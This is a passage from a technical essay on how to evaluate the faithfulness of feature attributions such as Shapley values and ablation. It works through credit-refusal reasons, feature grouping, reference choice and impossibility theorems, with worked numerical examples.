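The framework's entry rule excludes metrics that use a different standard, so the case for rival concepts is stronger than it first appears. Someone might hold that an explanation is faithful only if it follows the model's internal computation. For a regression tree trained on the two-bureau scores, that person would want the explanation to list the features tested on the applicant's path. Two trees can test different features on that path and still give every applicant the same score, and no metric based on scores could distinguish them. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of metric and explanation they studied. It seems right within that limit, but it doesn't settle what researchers who look inside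 neural networks should mean by "faithful".

There is also good evidence of measurement error. In reliability tests by Hedström and colleagues, one metric's rankings changed almost at random. For tabular data, Velmurugan and colleagues reported that fidelity results depended heavily on the test's settings.

Removing three features instead of one tests a different claim, so a different result need not be an error. Drawing a new random sample of feature sets with every setting fixed tests the same claim, so if the ranking changes, the metric is too noisy to use with that many samples. An evaluator should therefore repeat the measurement before looking for other reasons why two metrics disagree.

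### Choosing the reasons for a credit refusal

To show how a setting can narrow the choice, Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for selecting the principal reasons that US lenders must give for refusing credit. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed it while working for the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure has four steps:

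1. Choose a reference, which is the profile of an applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Group highly correlated features into factors, such as "past-due accounts".
3. Divide the difference in log-odds between the refused applicant and the reference among the factors, using Baseline Shapley.
4. Report the factors with the largest contributions.

Nair and colleagues demonstrated it on simulated data about 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features. The model, a neural network, refused anyone with a predicted default probability above 25%. One refused applicant had a probability of 86%, and her contributions were as follows:

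| Factor | Sum of separate features | Features grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Past-due accounts (three features) | 4.546 | 4.476 |
| Credit age | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Balances (two features) | −0.173 | −0.328 |
| Utilisation (two features) | −0.025 | −0.018 |
| Credit inquiries (two features) | 0 | 0 |

Grouping the features changes which reasons the notice gives. Separately, the three past-due features contributed 1.850, 1.712 and 0.984, so a notice limited to two reasons would have named the number of past-due accounts and the amount past due, which are nearly the same reason, and left out credit age. With grouping, it names past-due accounts and credit age.

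Shanklin and colleagues then turn the procedure into a metric to expose what it assumes. Suppose a notice N names k factors, and the metric replaces a set D of factors with the reference's values. With s as the log-odds of default, the notice's score is

$$\operatorname*{corr}_{D}\Bigl(s(x)-s(x\ \text{with}\ D\ \text{replaced}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\Bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of the notice's factors that are in D. The metric is related to faithfulness correlation, but it uses sets of every size from one factor to all but one, weighted so that the metric agrees with Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the procedure always selects the notice with the highest score. A bank therefore can't use this metric to check its notices independently, but it can use the metric to see which choices need a justification. They examine two of these choices, the reference and the treatment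 of joint effects.

### What the setting decides

There are good reasons to use a reference close to the cut-off in this setting. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant rather than approved her, and one of the methods in the official interpretation compares her with people who only just passed. The notice is also supposed to show her where she fell short, and comparing her with someone far above the standard does this poorly. The procedure allows a reference close to the cut-off, but the demonstration by Nair and colleagues used the 75th percentile of every feature, a profile with a default probability of only 1.6%.

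In the two-bureau example, the approved profile closest to the cut-off is (0, 0, 1), which has high debt and no late payment and scores 1. Measured against this profile, the applicant's Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5, 0), so debt is no longer a reason. That seems right for a refusal notice, because the lender approves people with high debt and would have refused her even without it. Ablation with the same reference gives (0, 0, 0), so it provides no reason for the refusal.

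Staying close to the cut-off still leaves a choice of reference group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of her available revolving credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, delinquency contributed most to her score. Her use of revolving credit contributed most when she was compared with those whose delinquency histories were more like hers, who used 27% on average. Her record and the model were the same in both comparisons, so each reason is accurate relative to its reference group.

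How to treat joint effects remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 equally between credit history and utilisation, so a notice that lists the two largest contributions names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

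Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve the problem in this case but fail in the two-bureau case, where changing either late-payment record alone has no effect. The law requires the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to rank factors that act together. Dividing joint effects among the factors makes sense if a principal reason is a factor with a large share of responsibility for the score, while single changes make more sense if the notice should help people find errors. When a notice has room for all the factors that matter, as a four-reason notice would here, the lender can avoid choosing between these rules by naming them all.

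### Grouping the two late-payment records

Grouping does resolve the dispute in the original two-bureau example. A and B record the same late payment, so treat them as one factor, with the clean record as the baseline again. The model then has two factors, and only three sets to remove:

| Factors removed | Actual fall | Fall implied by (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment (A and B) | 3 | 3 |
| High debt (C) | 1 | 1 |
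| Both | 4 | 4 |

Ablation gives (3, 1), the first two falls in the table. The Shapley values are also (3, 1), because the late payment adds 3 and the debt adds 1 whichever comes first. This attribution matches every line of the table, which no attribution could do when A and B were separate features, so its infidelity is 0 whichever sets the evaluator chooses.

Grouping also avoids impossible rows. With A and B in one factor, no test uses a row in which the bureaus disagree. The explanation is (3, 1) both for the original model and for the one that adds three points only if both bureaus report the payment. Sudjianto and Burakov group balance, credit limit and utilisation for the same reason. Utilisation is the ratio of the other two, so replacing only one of the three would create a record that no applicant could have.

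However, (3, 1) no longer contains any information about the separate records. An applicant can't tell from it whether getting bureau 1 to delete its record would help, although the answer differs between the two models.

Grouping also doesn't settle every case, because Shapley values and ablation still differ when separate factors interact. In the example above, short credit history and high utilisation interact, but they are different problems that an applicant would address in different ways. Merging them would remove the disagreement but give her a vaguer reason. In a model where everything interacts, a lender that kept merging would end up with a single factor covering the whole application.

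Grouping features can also change the contributions of features outside the groups. In the Wells Fargo example, credit age stayed a single feature, but its contribution rose from 1.565 to 1.785 when the other features were grouped. If the contributions were closer together, such a shift could change which reasons the applicant receives. A lender should therefore fix its groups before it sees the results, on grounds such as an accounting identity or a shared source.

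### What some attributions cannot reveal

For some questions, no choice of metric will help, because the attribution doesn't contain the answer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for attributions that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. An attribution method is complete if its numbers always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline:

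$$\sum_j \phi_j=f(x)-E[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Ablation is not complete, because its attributions for the two-bureau applicant add up to 1, not 4.

The theorem concerns questions about how the model responds when one feature moves within some distance of its present value. For example, would a somewhat higher income raise or lower this applicant's risk score? Suppose a loan officer has to decide between the two answers from the attribution alone. Call the chance of recognising a model in which the score rises the sensitivity, and the chance of recognising one in which it falls the specificity, each taken for the worst case among all possible models. Then

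$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

A coin toss achieves exactly 1, with 0.5 for each. So the attribution gives the officer no guarantee of doing better than guessing.

An invented example with one feature shows why. Two models score an applicant who earns 2,000 a month, and the baseline income is 4,000:

| Monthly income | Risk score, model P | Risk score, model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (applicant) | 4 | 4 |
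| 2,500 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 4,000 (baseline) | 2 | 2 |

Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 4 − 2 = 2 under both models. But a raise of 500 lowers her risk score under P and increases it under Q. Linearity extends the example to models that add other features to these scores. For any attribution value and any behaviour near the applicant, the general proof constructs a model that has both.

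The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and the baseline must include values outside the range in question. Second, the possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a wide range of behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe them correctly. Boosted trees produce steps, so the condition as written doesn't cover them, but one could draw P and Q with steps just as easily.

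Knowing more about the model can also rule out the troublesome cases. Nair and colleagues forced their network's predicted risk to move in only one direction with each of six of its ten features, and they recommend such constraints for credit models generally. If the bank imposed one on income, Q would be impossible. The officer would then know from the constraint, not from the attribution, that a raise can't increase the score.

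The theorem concerns what people can infer from complete and linear attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey summarise it more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to showing this, with a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that some of them nearly duplicate others.

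Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and moved each feature by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell which direction of change raised the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better, but only sometimes.

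SHAP values compare the applicant with a baseline and were never meant to predict the effect of a small change, but people do use them to advise applicants on such changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then, where possible, running the model on the changes in question. By their formula, five random trials have a 92% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%, if the output can't change faster than the input. If ten features change together, a chance of over 90% takes about 20,000 trials. In the two-bureau example, one run shows whether deleting bureau 1's record would help the applicant. This answer is the model's own output, so it doesn't need a faithfulness metric.

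### What a report of a metric should state

When a lender does use an attribution, it should report the claim it tested and the reasons for its choices along with the score. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attributions, and a metric has assumptions of its own. For the two-bureau applicant, a report could look like this:

| What to state | The lender's entry |
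|---|---|
| Claim | The late payment accounts for the whole difference between her score and that of an approved applicant near the cut-off. |
| Reference | High debt and no late payment (score 1), because the notice has to explain why she did not pass |
| Factors | A and B together, because they record the same payment; C separately |
| Comparisons | Replace each factor alone, then both |
| Mark and combination | Squared gap between implied and actual fall, averaged, because the claim is about amounts |
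| Result | 0 for the explanation (3, 0); 6 for a false one with the numbers swapped |
| Measurement error | None, because the test covers every set; for a larger table, the variation between repeated samples |
| Open choice | With A and B separate, Shapley values would give each record 1.5 and ablation would give each 0 |

An applicant who wants to dispute only one bureau's record could then object to the grouping, and an auditor could recalculate the score with A and B treated separately.
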